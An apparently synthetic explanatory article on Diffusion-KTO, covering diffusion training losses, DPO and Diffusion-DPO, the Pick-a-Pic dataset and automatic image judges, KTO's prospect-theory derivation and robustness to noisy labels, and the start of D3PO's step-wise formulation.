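# Training diffusion models on liked and disliked images with the KTO loss

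## Background: diffusion models and training on image preferences

Diffusion-KTO fine-tunes a text-to-image model on images that people have marked one at a time as liked or disliked. The main earlier methods for training image generators directly on human taste needed comparisons, in which someone looks at two images made from the same prompt and picks the better one. Comparisons are scarcer than single marks because somebody has to prepare the pairs and find people to judge them. Li, Kallidromitis and colleagues (2024) introduced Diffusion-KTO in *Aligning Diffusion Models by Optimizing Human Utility* to remove that requirement. They borrowed the loss of Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which trains language models on single labelled answers. They assert that thumbs-up and thumbs-down marks are abundant online but don't count them, and their main experiment uses a comparison dataset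 split into single images.

### The denoising loss

A diffusion model makes images by removing noise, and it learns to do so from images that its trainers have deliberately spoiled. Ho, Jain and Abbeel (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models*, set out the standard recipe. A training step takes a clean image $x_0$, picks a noise level $t$ at random between 1 and $T$ (they used $T = 1000$), and mixes the image with random Gaussian noise $\epsilon$:

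$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

The number $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as $t$ rises, so $x_1$ looks almost like the original and $x_T$ looks like static. A neural network predicts the noise from the noisy image and the noise level.

Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, added two things that matter here. They ran the whole process on a compressed code of the image instead of its pixels, which cuts the cost of training, and they fed the network a text prompt $c$. Stable Diffusion, the family of open models on which most of the work below builds, follows this design. With the prompt included, the loss is

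$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ its weights, and $\mathbb{E}$ an average over images, noise and noise levels. (For Stable Diffusion, $x_0$ is the compressed code.) Since the mixing formula gives $x_t$ in one go, each update needs only one image, one noise level and one guess. Generation is slower. The program starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, removing a little of the predicted noise each time, until a clean image remains.

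The simplest way to use human feedback is to keep the denoising loss and change the data. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) discards the disliked images and continues training on the liked ones.

### Why the probability of a finished image is out of reach

Methods that also learn from rejected outputs came from language models, and they need to know how probable the model makes a whole output. A language model gives this number easily: it writes one word fragment at a time, and multiplying the probabilities of the fragments yields the probability of the text. With a diffusion model, a great many different sequences of noisy images can end in the same picture, and its probability is a sum over all of them:

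$$p_\theta(x_0) = \int p_\theta(x_0, x_1, \ldots, x_T)\; dx_1 \cdots dx_T$$

The probability of any single sequence is easy to compute, because each denoising step is a Gaussian distribution with a simple formula. But the integral is impractical to compute, because it covers every possible chain of $T$ noisy images, each made of thousands of numbers. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives this as the reason the usual feedback training for language models does not carry over to latent diffusion models.

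Ho and colleagues instead trained on an upper bound on $-\log p_\theta(x_0)$. The bound is a sum with one term per noise level, and each term reduces to a weighted squared error in the predicted noise. They got better images by dropping the weights, which gives the loss above. A low denoising error on an image is therefore a stand-in for a high probability of that image, and both Diffusion-DPO and Diffusion-KTO use this substitution.

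### The reference model and the implicit reward

Training hard on a narrow set of preferences can ruin a model that already draws well. Preference methods guard against this with a reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model, and measure how far the trained model has drifted from it with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[\log \frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)}\right]$$

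The KL divergence is the average, over images drawn from the trained model, of the logarithm of the ratio between an image's probability under the trained model and its probability under the reference model. It is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise. Swapping the two models generally changes the value.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses this quantity as a brake. Its practitioners first fit a reward model $r(c, x)$ to human judgments, and then tune the generator to maximize

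$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(c, x)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta \,\|\, p_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the price of drifting. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes this two-stage procedure as complex and often unstable, and gives that as the motive for doing without a reward model.

The way round it starts from a known result: the distribution that maximizes the expression above is

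$$p^*(x|c) = \frac{1}{Z(c)}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\, \exp\!\left(\frac{r(c,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $Z(c)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities for prompt $c$ add up to one. Nobody can compute it, because it sums over every possible image. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(c,x) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)} + \beta \log Z(c)$$

Rafailov and colleagues introduced Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) for language models in 2023. DPO replaces $p^*$ with the model being trained. The log-ratio of this model to the reference model then acts as the *implicit reward*, so no separate reward model is needed. Leaving the constant aside, an output has a positive implicit reward when training has made it more probable than it was under the reference model.

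DPO connects this reward to human choices with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers output $x^w$ to output $x^l$ is $\sigma(r(c, x^w) - r(c, x^l))$. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the sigmoid function, which rises from 0 to 1. Both outputs answer the same prompt, so the unknown term $\beta \log Z(c)$ appears in both rewards and cancels in the subtraction. A loss for individually labeled images has no second reward to subtract, so it must handle this term another way.

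### The Diffusion-DPO loss

DPO still contains $p_\theta(x|c)$, the number a diffusion model cannot supply. Wallace and colleagues got past this in 2023 with Diffusion-DPO, the method against which Diffusion-KTO is usually measured. Kang, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Direct Preference Optimization in Diffusion Models*, give the derivation in compact form. It replaces the finished image with the entire chain of noisy images that leads to it, whose probability is a plain product of Gaussian steps. The log-ratio of two such products is a sum over steps, and this sum sits inside the function $-\log\sigma$. Because that function is convex, Jensen's inequality allows the average over steps to move outside it, at the cost of turning the exact loss into an upper bound. A single random noise level then suffices for each update. One obstacle remains, since the chains should come from the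 trained model's own denoising process, which is expensive to run. Diffusion-DPO simply adds noise to the finished image, as in ordinary training. The result is

$$L = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\Big(\beta\, T\, \lambda(t)\,\big[\,r_t(x^w_0) - r_t(x^l_0)\,\big]\Big)\right]$$

$$r_t(x_0) = \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2 - \lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2$$

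The terms are as follows.

- $x^w_0$ and $x^l_0$ are the preferred and the rejected image for the same prompt, both noised to the same level $t$.
- $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network in training and $\epsilon_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the frozen reference model. Each guesses the noise in each image, which makes four squared errors in all.
- $r_t$ is the *step reward*: the reference model's error minus the trained model's error. It is positive when the trained model removes the noise better than the reference model does.
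- $\lambda(t)$ is a weight for each noise level. Kang and colleagues note that earlier work treated it as a constant, and in practice it disappears into $\beta$ together with the number of steps $T$.
- $\beta$ multiplies the difference between the step rewards. The larger it is, the sooner the loss counts a pair as settled, and the less the trained model departs from the reference model.

At the start of training the two networks are identical, so every step reward is zero and every pair has a loss of $\log 2$, about 0.69. As an invented example, suppose that later the trained model's error is 0.0004 below the reference model's on the preferred image and 0.0002 above it on the rejected image. The difference in step rewards is 0.0006. Multiplying this by a combined factor of 5,000 gives 3. The sigmoid of 3 is about 0.95, so the loss drops to about 0.05. This pair then affects the weights roughly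 a tenth as much as it did at the start, so training shifts toward pairs that the model still gets wrong.

The loss depends only on the difference between the two step rewards, so it can fall because the model gets better at the preferred image or because the model gets worse at the rejected one. The loss can fall even if the model gets worse at both, as long as it gets worse by more on the rejected image.

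Another criticism is that Diffusion-DPO minimizes the KL divergence in the wrong direction. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Divergence Minimization Preference Optimization for Diffusion Model Alignment*, derive that it in effect minimizes the divergence from the ideal distribution to the trained one, which pushes a model to cover everything people might like instead of concentrating on what they like most. They blame this for blurry or diluted images and propose minimizing the divergence in the opposite direction. Their theorem assumes that the training images come from the reference model, which is not the case when Stable Diffusion 1.5 is trained on the usual dataset.

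### Pick-a-Pic v2

That dataset is Pick-a-Pic v2, the second release of a public dataset of choices made by people generating images for their own purposes. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) introduced the web application used to collect them. The user types a prompt, sees two images, and picks one or declares a tie. The application then keeps the winner and replaces the loser with a new image, and the user chooses again. This repeats until the user changes the prompt, so an image can win one round and lose the next. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5.

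Kirstain and colleagues recruited users through social media instead of paying crowd workers because they reasoned that people who want a picture judge it better than people who do not. Users had to log in with a Gmail or Discord account, and the team banned those who clicked implausibly fast. By the time of the paper, the application had gathered 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users. *FestDPO* (2026) reports that version 2 of the dataset has 851,293 pairs on 58,960 prompts, with 500 more prompts for testing. That is fewer than the million or more examples that Kirstain and colleagues announced for the release, and most of the difference is probably ties, which a pairwise loss does not use.

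The choices are unevenly spread across prompts. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) found in *Human Preference Score v2* that the 4.7% of distinct prompts that recur more than 50 times accounted for 34.9% of the examples in the first version. A model trained on this data learns disproportionately from a few long sessions. The records also carry anonymous user identifiers, which *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) used to group the choices by person.

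### The five automatic judges

Asking people to compare images is slow, so most published results come from automatic judges, which are networks that score images. A model's *win rate* is the share of test prompts for which the judge scores its image higher than the one another model generates. Five judges are used repeatedly in this literature.

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder, trained to give an image and its caption similar encodings. The similarity between the two encodings measures how well a picture matches its prompt, but doesn't take human judgments of quality into account. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) describes the LAION Aesthetics predictor as a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder that predicts the rating, from 1 to 10, that people would give a picture, without using the prompt.

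The other three predict choices between images made from the same prompt. Kirstain and colleagues produced PickScore by fine-tuning CLIP on the first version of Pick-a-Pic. HPS v2 is also a fine-tuned CLIP, but Wu, Hao and colleagues trained it on rankings by contractors, who saw images from several generators as well as real photographs. For ImageReward, Xu and colleagues started from BLIP, another vision-language network. Their annotators rated each image for fit to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness before ranking the images by preference.

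| Judge | What it learned to predict | Human data | Sees the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Which caption belongs to an image | None on quality | Yes |
| LAION Aesthetics | A rating from 1 to 10 | Ratings of photographs and generated images | No |
| PickScore | Which image a Pick-a-Pic user chose | 583,747 training examples | Yes |
| HPS v2 | Which image a contractor ranked higher | 798,090 choices, including the test set | Yes |
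| ImageReward | Which image a trained annotator ranked higher | 136,892 comparisons, including the test set | Yes |

None of these scoring models is very reliable on a single pair of images. Kirstain and colleagues tested them on held-out Pick-a-Pic choices and measured 70.5% accuracy for PickScore, 61.1% for ImageReward, 60.8% for a large CLIP model and 56.8% for the aesthetics predictor. Random guessing also scores 56.8% on this test, because ties earn half a point. Friends and colleagues of the team, who did not know what the original user had in mind, reached 68.0%. Xu and colleagues found that their own annotators agreed with one another only 65.3% of the time. Averages over many prompts are more reliable. Across nine image models, PickScore's win rates had a correlation of 0.917 with those from human raters.

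PickScore is the least independent metric for models fine-tuned on Pick-a-Pic, because it was trained on preferences from the same population of users. A high PickScore win rate therefore partly reflects how well the model fit its training data. HPS v2 and ImageReward are better outside checks because they were trained on other people's judgments. A win on LAION Aesthetics alone is weak evidence that the image shows what the user asked for.

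### Earlier uses of good and bad labels

Diffusion models had been trained using single labels before 2024. In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2023) generated 27,528 images with Stable Diffusion 1.5 from prompts such as "two green dogs on the table" and had people mark each image good or bad according to whether it matched its prompt. They fitted a reward model to predict these labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad, then fine-tuned the generator with a denoising loss that weighted each image by its predicted reward. An image with a reward near zero has almost no effect on training, so the generator learns to imitate the good images but hardly learns to avoid the bad ones. Human raters saw up to a 47% improvement in how well images matched their prompts, with a mild loss of image quality.

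Lee and colleagues chose good/bad labels because their criterion was clear, such as whether a picture shows two green dogs. They expected rankings to be more informative for artistic or open-ended prompts. Diffusion-KTO nevertheless applies single labels to general taste.

Wu, Sun and colleagues put the preference label into the prompt. They trained a classifier on 25,205 choices by users of a Discord channel and used it to sort a separate collection of generated images into preferred and non-preferred. They fine-tuned Stable Diffusion on both sets, putting "Weird image." before the prompt of each non-preferred image. At generation time, they used the same words as a negative prompt to steer the model away from what it had learned to associate with them. Li and colleagues later adapted the idea as a baseline to compare with Diffusion-KTO. They added "good image" or "bad image" to each prompt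 and trained on both kinds of image with the ordinary denoising loss.

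## The KTO loss and the prospect theory behind it

*KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) trains language models on single labelled answers. It keeps DPO's implicit reward and passes it through a curve that resembles how people value gains and losses of money. The curve comes from prospect theory, an account of how people choose between gambles. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992.

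### How people value gains and losses

In classical decision theory, a person judges a gamble by the wealth it could leave them with. In prospect theory, the person judges it by the changes it could bring, measured from some starting point. Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, described the value of an outcome $z$ with a power function. With $d = z - z_0$ for the change from the starting point $z_0$, it is

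$$v = d^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a gain } (d \ge 0), \qquad v = -\lambda\,|d|^{\,\alpha} \;\text{ for a loss } (d < 0)$$

They estimated the parameters from the choices of 25 graduate students, who compared gambles with sure amounts of money in three one-hour sessions. The median $\alpha$ was 0.88 and the median $\lambda$ was 2.25.

The function has three features, and KTO treats each differently. The *reference point* $z_0$ divides outcomes into gains and losses. A bonus of \$500 is a gain to someone who expected nothing and a loss to someone who expected \$1,000. *Diminishing sensitivity* comes from the exponent. Because 0.88 is less than 1, doubling a gain multiplies its value by only 1.84. The curve is therefore concave above the reference point and convex below it, and people tend to take a sure gain over a gamble but gamble to avoid a sure loss. *Loss aversion* is the factor $\lambda$,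 which makes losing \$100 weigh 2.25 times as much as winning \$100. When the students were offered a coin flip that could lose them \$100, the median student wanted a possible win of \$202 before accepting.

The figure of 2.25 is probably too high for people in general. *Meta-Analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss-Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2021) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and put the mean between 1.8 and 2.1. It also cites a narrower reanalysis of raw data from 17 articles, which gave 1.31.

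Prospect theory also describes how people misjudge probabilities, for instance by giving rare events too much weight. Ethayarajh and colleagues left this part out, arguing that users never see the full range of what a language model might have written.

### Building the loss

KTO first needs something to play the part of money. It uses DPO's implicit reward for an output $x$ to a prompt $c$, without the factor $\beta$, which comes back in the next step:

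$$r_\theta(c,x) = \log\frac{p_\theta(x|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)}$$

Ethayarajh and colleagues then replaced the power function with the sigmoid $\sigma$, because the exponent made training numerically unstable. The slope of $z^{0.88}$ grows without limit as $z$ approaches zero, where every example starts. Like the power function, the sigmoid is concave above its midpoint and convex below it. A factor $\beta$ multiplies the reward before it enters the sigmoid, so a larger $\beta$ makes the curve flatten sooner.

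The KTO loss replaces the loss-aversion coefficient $\lambda$ with two class weights, $\lambda_D$ for liked ("desirable") outputs and $\lambda_U$ for disliked ("undesirable") ones.

DPO measures each liked output against one rejected output. Ethayarajh and colleagues assumed instead that people judge an output against everything the model could have produced, so they set the reference point to the average reward of the trained model's own outputs. This average is the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model, $z_0 = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_\theta\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

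Sampling enough outputs to compute it would be slow, so KTO uses a rough estimate from each training batch. The complete loss for one example, in the two-branch form that Afanasyev and Iov (2026), in *SLIME*, also use, is

$$L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\,\big[1-\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(c,x)-z_0)\big)\big] & \text{if } x \text{ is liked} \\ \lambda_U\,\sigma\big(\beta\,(r_\theta(c,x)-z_0)\big) & \text{if } x \text{ is disliked} \end{cases}$$

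Lowering the KTO loss means raising the reward of liked outputs above $z_0$ and pushing the reward of disliked outputs below it. At the start every reward is zero, and with class weights of 1 every example has a KTO loss of 0.5. In an invented example with $\beta = 0.1$, the reward of a liked text has risen to 10. If $z_0$ is 4, the text counts as a gain of 6, the sigmoid of 0.6 is about 0.65, and the KTO loss is 0.35. If the model has drifted so far that $z_0$ is 12, the same text counts as a loss of 2, and the KTO loss is 0.55.

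Ethayarajh and colleagues intend $z_0$ to discourage the model from making liked outputs more probable in some crude way. They reason that such a change also moves the model away from the reference model, so $z_0$ rises too and the apparent progress vanishes. The mechanism is weaker than this suggests, because KTO treats $z_0$ as a constant when it computes an update. A rise in $z_0$ does not itself pull the model back; it only changes how strongly each example counts, by shifting the example to another place on the curve.

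Subtracting $z_0$ can also remove the unknown constant $Z(c)$, which DPO removes by comparing two outputs for the same prompt. The term $\beta \log Z(c)$ is the same for every output to a given prompt, so it is also in their average reward and cancels when that average is subtracted. The cancellation is exact only if each prompt has its own $z_0$, but KTO shares one estimate across a batch.

### Human-aware losses

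Ethayarajh and colleagues placed KTO in a wider family, which they named *human-aware losses*. A loss belongs to the family if it has the form

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[a\; v\big(r_\theta(c,x) - \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim Q}[r_\theta(c,x')]\big)\Big] + C$$

where

- $r_\theta$ is the log-ratio above, possibly multiplied by a fixed factor;
- $Q$ is a distribution over outputs whose average reward serves as the reference point;
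- $v$ is any function that never decreases;
- $a$ is a nonzero number that may differ from example to example, and $C$ is a constant that depends only on the data.

DPO fits this form when the rejected output $x^l$ is the reference point. If $Q$ puts all its weight on $x^l$, the log-ratio is multiplied by $\beta$, and $v = \log\sigma$, $a = -1$ and $C = 0$, the expression becomes $-\log\sigma\big(\beta r_\theta(c,x^w) - \beta r_\theta(c,x^l)\big)$, which is the DPO loss. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that PPO-Clip, the loss of the reinforcement-learning algorithm that RLHF traditionally uses, also fits.

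Ordinary likelihood training and conditional fine-tuning do not use human-aware losses. When the trained model and the reference model are the same, every reward is zero, so a human-aware loss must have the same value whichever model it is. The losses in these two methods vary with the model. Conditional fine-tuning marks each training text as good or bad, much as a baseline for Diffusion-KTO used the prompts "good image" and "bad image".

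Being human-aware guarantees little about a loss. A loss built on a straight line qualifies because the line never decreases, even though it has neither diminishing sensitivity nor loss aversion. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared two human-aware losses with two others and found that the human-aware ones did at least as well at every model size, but the gap was statistically significant only from 13 billion parameters up. This comparison cannot show that being human-aware caused the improvement, because the four methods differ in many other ways.

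### How much prospect theory survives

The KTO loss keeps the reference point from prospect theory but replaces a person's expectations with a statistic of the model. It also keeps diminishing sensitivity, in a much stronger form. With an exponent of 0.88, the slope of the human curve at a gain of \$100 is still 58% of its slope at \$1, and Tversky and Kahneman called the curvature for gains slight. The sigmoid's slope at an input of 5 is less than 3% of its slope at 0.

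The default settings remove loss aversion. The sigmoid is symmetric about its midpoint, so with $\lambda_D = \lambda_U$ a step below the reference point counts as much as an equal step above it. Unequal class weights would not quite restore loss aversion, because they depend on the label. A liked output gets the weight $\lambda_D$ whether its reward is above or below $z_0$. Ethayarajh and colleagues acknowledge that their weights match the original loss-aversion coefficient only once training has put all liked outputs above the reference point and all disliked ones below.

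DPO was not derived from prospect theory, but it is closer to the theory on this point. Its curve, $\log\sigma$, is steeper for losses than for gains, with a slope of 0.88 at $-2$ and 0.12 at $+2$.

Descriptions of KTO often miss this. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026), a review of preference methods, still presents KTO's losses as asymmetric because of loss aversion. In practice, people commonly leave the weights equal, and *Decomposing the Delta* (2026) sets both to 1.0. There is also some evidence that humanlike loss aversion would hurt performance. When Ethayarajh and colleagues halved the weight on liked outputs, so that disliked ones counted twice as much, the model's score on BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 52.6 to 30.5.

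The authors write that a value function for money gambles is "almost certainly different from how humans perceive the relative goodness of text". Two of them returned to prospect theory in *Humanline*, where Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025) restored the misjudgment of probabilities that KTO had left out. They also note that the theory isn't guaranteed to extend to the outputs of generative models. Prospect theory explains where the shape of the loss came from, but whether the loss is good depends on how it behaves in training.

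### KTO without the psychology

The same loss also follows from statistics alone. Wang, Li and Liu (2025), in *PIPA*, treat the label as something to predict. Suppose that good outputs come from the trained model and bad outputs from the reference model, and that before anyone looks at the output, the odds of bad to good are $e^{z_0}$ to 1. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a particular output is good:

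$$p(\text{good}\,|\,c,x) = \frac{p_\theta(x|c)}{p_\theta(x|c) + p_{\mathrm{ref}}(x|c)\,e^{z_0}} = \sigma\big(r_\theta(c,x) - z_0\big)$$

This is KTO's sigmoid with $\beta = 1$. With equal class weights, minimizing the KTO loss is the same as maximizing the average probability of the correct label under two constraints. The distribution of bad outputs must equal the reference model's distribution, and the log-odds of bad to good must equal the KL divergence between the trained model and the reference model.

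Neither constraint plausibly describes the data. A reference model produces good outputs as well as bad ones, and there is no reason for the share of bad outputs in a dataset to grow as the model in training drifts. Wang and colleagues call the second constraint unnatural and replace it with a share that the model learns.

KTO maximizes the average probability of the correct label, whereas fitting a classifier normally means maximizing the average *logarithm* of that probability. The logarithm has no lower limit, so one confidently wrong prediction can add an arbitrarily large loss. With KTO, the loss on any example is at most 1 when the class weights are 1.

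### Extreme rewards and wrong labels

The cap on the loss determines which examples train the model. Write $z = r_\theta(c,x) - z_0$ for the distance from the reference point. The gradient for one example is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\mathrm{KTO}} = \mp\,\lambda\,\beta\;\sigma(\beta z)\big(1-\sigma(\beta z)\big)\;\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(x|c)$$

with a minus sign and $\lambda_D$ for a liked output, and a plus sign and $\lambda_U$ for a disliked one. The product $\sigma(1-\sigma)$ is 0.25 at the reference point, 0.045 when $\beta z$ is 3 or $-3$, and 0.007 when it is 5 or $-5$. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that an example's contribution tends to zero as its reward goes to plus or minus infinity, provided that the gradient of the log-probability stays bounded.

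DPO's corresponding factor also shrinks for pairs that the model already ranks correctly, but it approaches 1 for pairs that the model ranks badly wrong, so those pairs move the weights most. In KTO, by contrast, a liked output that the trained model has come to treat as very improbable hardly moves the weights.

KTO learns little from a liked output with a very negative reward. Ethayarajh and colleagues argue that such an output may well be mislabelled, in which case ignoring it helps. But if the label is right and the example is merely hard, the model misses something it needed to learn and underfits. To counter this, they suggest a lower $\beta$, which keeps more examples on the steep part of the curve, and more passes through the data.

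This filter cannot work at the start of training, because every example begins with a reward of zero, where the curve is steepest. A mislabelled output therefore has its full effect early on, and it loses influence only after training on the rest of the data has made its reward extreme.

The symmetry of the sigmoid provides a second kind of protection, which applies from the first update. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, study losses for which the cost under a label and the cost under the opposite label always add up to a constant $K$. If a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels are wrong, the average loss becomes

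$$(1-\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon\,(K - L) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,L + \varepsilon K$$

With the sigmoid loss, the model that has the lowest loss on clean labels also has the lowest loss on noisy ones, as long as fewer than half the labels are wrong. DPO's logarithmic loss lacks this property.

Their proof is for pairs, where swapping the two outputs flips the label. The swap lets them cover errors that favor one side, but single labels have no equivalent. With equal class weights, KTO's two branches add up to 1, so the same algebra applies when people mislabel liked and disliked outputs equally often. With 20% of labels wrong at random, the average gradient keeps its direction and shrinks to 60% of its size. The argument fails if the errors are one-sided, for example because users press "like" out of politeness but never press "dislike" by accident.

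### When people disagree

Labels can also conflict because people want different things. Ethayarajh and colleagues analyze a prompt with two outputs, $a$ and $b$, where a majority $p$ of the comparisons favor $a$ and the rest favor $b$. For DPO, the best possible model satisfies

$$\frac{p_\theta(a|c)}{p_\theta(b|c)} = \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta} \frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|c)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(b|c)}$$

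With $p = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the first factor on the right is 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58. If the reference model makes $b$ more than 58 times as probable as $a$, the best DPO model still produces $b$, the minority's choice, more often than $a$. With a 55% majority, a ratio of 7.5 is enough.

Splitting the comparisons for KTO labels $a$ as liked in a fraction $p$ of cases and disliked in the other $1-p$, with the fractions reversed for $b$. With equal class weights, the conflicting labels partly cancel, leaving a net push of relative size $2p-1$ that raises $a$ and lowers $b$. Each update therefore makes $a$ more probable relative to $b$, however strongly the reference model favored $b$.

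The current version of the paper proves this only when the prompt has two possible outputs, the class weights are equal, and the reference point stays fixed during the update. The theorem gives the direction of an update but doesn't establish where training ends. The proof doesn't cover image generators, which have far more than two possible outputs.

DPO's result also may not be a fault. DPO stays near the reference model because its objective penalizes drifting from it, and a slim majority may be a poor reason to overturn a strong prior. Ethayarajh and colleagues themselves warn that siding with the majority conflicts with many theories of fairness. They advise using DPO when the comparisons have little noise and few contradictions, and KTO when the data is noisy and contradictory or when the feedback was collected as single labels.

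A third theoretical argument is that a model can fit people's comparisons without maximizing the value they get from its outputs. Adding a constant to the reward of every output for a prompt leaves all comparisons unchanged, but it changes each output's value if the reference point stays fixed. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest this may be why KTO succeeds even on the comparison data that DPO is designed for.

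### The language-model tests of 2024

The experiments in the KTO paper used models that are now several generations old, and matter here mainly because they led others to try the loss elsewhere. Ethayarajh and colleagues trained seven Pythia and Llama models with 1.4 to 30 billion parameters. They split each comparison into one liked and one disliked output. GPT-4 judged each model's answers against the reference answers in the dataset.

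After supervised fine-tuning, KTO was competitive with DPO at every size. Without supervised fine-tuning, KTO beat DPO on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. There was no significant difference on the Pythia models. All methods used DPO's usual learning rate, but KTO later turned out to work best at two to ten times that rate, so this setup did not favor KTO.

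The KTO model also did better than the DPO model in a human evaluation. Annotators preferred the KTO model's answer to the dataset's answer in 72.9% of 214 comparisons, against 62.1% for the DPO model.

Because the data came from comparisons, KTO might have benefited from seeing both outputs for each prompt. The team tested this in two ways. First, they trained Mistral-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on only one output per prompt, which removed 72% of the data. KTO's win rate against the dataset's answers was 63.1%, compared with 65.2% on all the data and 60.0% for DPO. The margins of error overlap, so this shows that KTO performed comparably to DPO with far less data, but not that it was better. Second, they discarded up to 90% of the liked outputs for Llama-7B and raised $\lambda_D$ to compensate. KTO still outperformed DPO trained on the full set.

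In a further set of runs, the team changed the curve itself. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the UltraFeedback dataset and scored it on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), hard reasoning (BBH), multilingual question answering (TydiQA), and open-ended instructions (AlpacaEval 2, a win rate).

| Training | GSM8K | BBH | TydiQA | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 39.0 | 46.3 | 36.3 | 6.4 |
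| DPO | 40.0 | 44.1 | 36.5 | 7.8 |
| KTO | 53.5 | 52.6 | 31.2 | 12.5 |
| KTO, one output per prompt | 50.0 | 49.9 | 37.7 | 11.6 |
| KTO, concave curve ($\log\sigma$) | 42.5 | 43.2 | 36.6 | 7.4 |
| KTO, straight line | 42.0 | 6.1 | 33.6 | 10.3 |

With DPO's concave curve in place of the sigmoid, KTO scored within a few points of DPO on every test. Its scores fell on GSM8K, BBH and AlpacaEval 2 and rose on TydiQA. So on this dataset, most of KTO's advantage came from the curve flattening for losses, and little came from using single labels. With a straight line, the BBH score collapsed, probably because without any flattening the push on an output never weakens, and the model can go on lowering the probability of disliked text indefinitely. Standard KTO did worst on TydiQA, where it scored below the model it started from.

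Later tests on language models have been less consistent. Wang and colleagues trained two 7-billion-parameter models on mathematics problems with paired answers. On GSM8K, KTO beat DPO with DeepSeek's model (76.7% to 68.4%) but trailed it with Qwen's (62.5% to 67.2%). On unpaired answers, their own variant, which learns the share of good outputs and uses a logarithmic loss, scored 81.0% with DeepSeek's model, compared with 76.0% for KTO. This complicates the curve tests' finding that a logarithm hurt KTO, since it did no visible harm in a variant that also dropped the fixed reference point.

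KTO and DPO also both do worse when they train on a fixed set of outputs than when they train online, with the model generating new outputs for a reward model to score. Liu and colleagues found that the online versions had win rates 1.3 to 1.6 times as high on open-ended instructions. They closed that gap on fixed data by regularly updating the reference model during training and limiting how far any token's probability ratio could move from 1.

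## From whole outputs to single denoising steps

KTO's reward depends on the probability of a finished output. For a diffusion model, this probability is impractical to compute because it is a sum over every chain of noisy images that could have led to the final image. Li and colleagues avoided the sum by scoring a single denoising step instead of the finished image.

Scoring the one chain that produced the image would be closer to the original loss, but it takes a lot of memory, because the computer has to hold the intermediate results of every pass through the network until it has worked out the gradient. *Using Human Feedback to Fine-tune Diffusion Models without Any Reward Model* (Yang, Tao and colleagues, 2023) puts the memory needed at about 6 gigabytes per noisy image, even when only small add-on matrices are trained. A chain usually has 20 to 50 noisy images, and the paper estimates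 that training on a whole chain would take more than 100 gigabytes.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Yang and colleagues' answer was D3PO (Direct Preference for Denoising Diffusion Policy Optimization), which trains on one step at a time. They described image generation in the language of reinforcement learning, as a series of decisions:

- The *state* $s$ is what the model has in front of it: the prompt $c$, the noise level $t$ and the current noisy image $x_t$.
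- The *action* $a$ is the slightly cleaner image $x_{t-1}$ that the model produces next.
- The *policy* is the probability of each action in a given state, which for a diffusion model is the Gaussian step $p_\theta(x_{t-1}|x_t, c)$.

A person judges only the final image, so a single step has no reward of its own. It does have a *value* $Q^*(s,a)$, the total reward to expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$ and making the best choices from then on. D3PO maximizes this value minus a penalty for drifting from the reference model:

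$$\mathbb{E}\left[Q^*(s,a)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(a|s)\,\|\,p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)\big)$$

This is the RLHF objective with a step in place of a finished output, so the rearrangement that gave DPO its implicit reward also works here. With $p^*$ for the best policy, it gives

$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta \log\frac{p^*(a|s)}{p_{\mathrm{ref}}(a|s)} + \beta\log Z(s)$$

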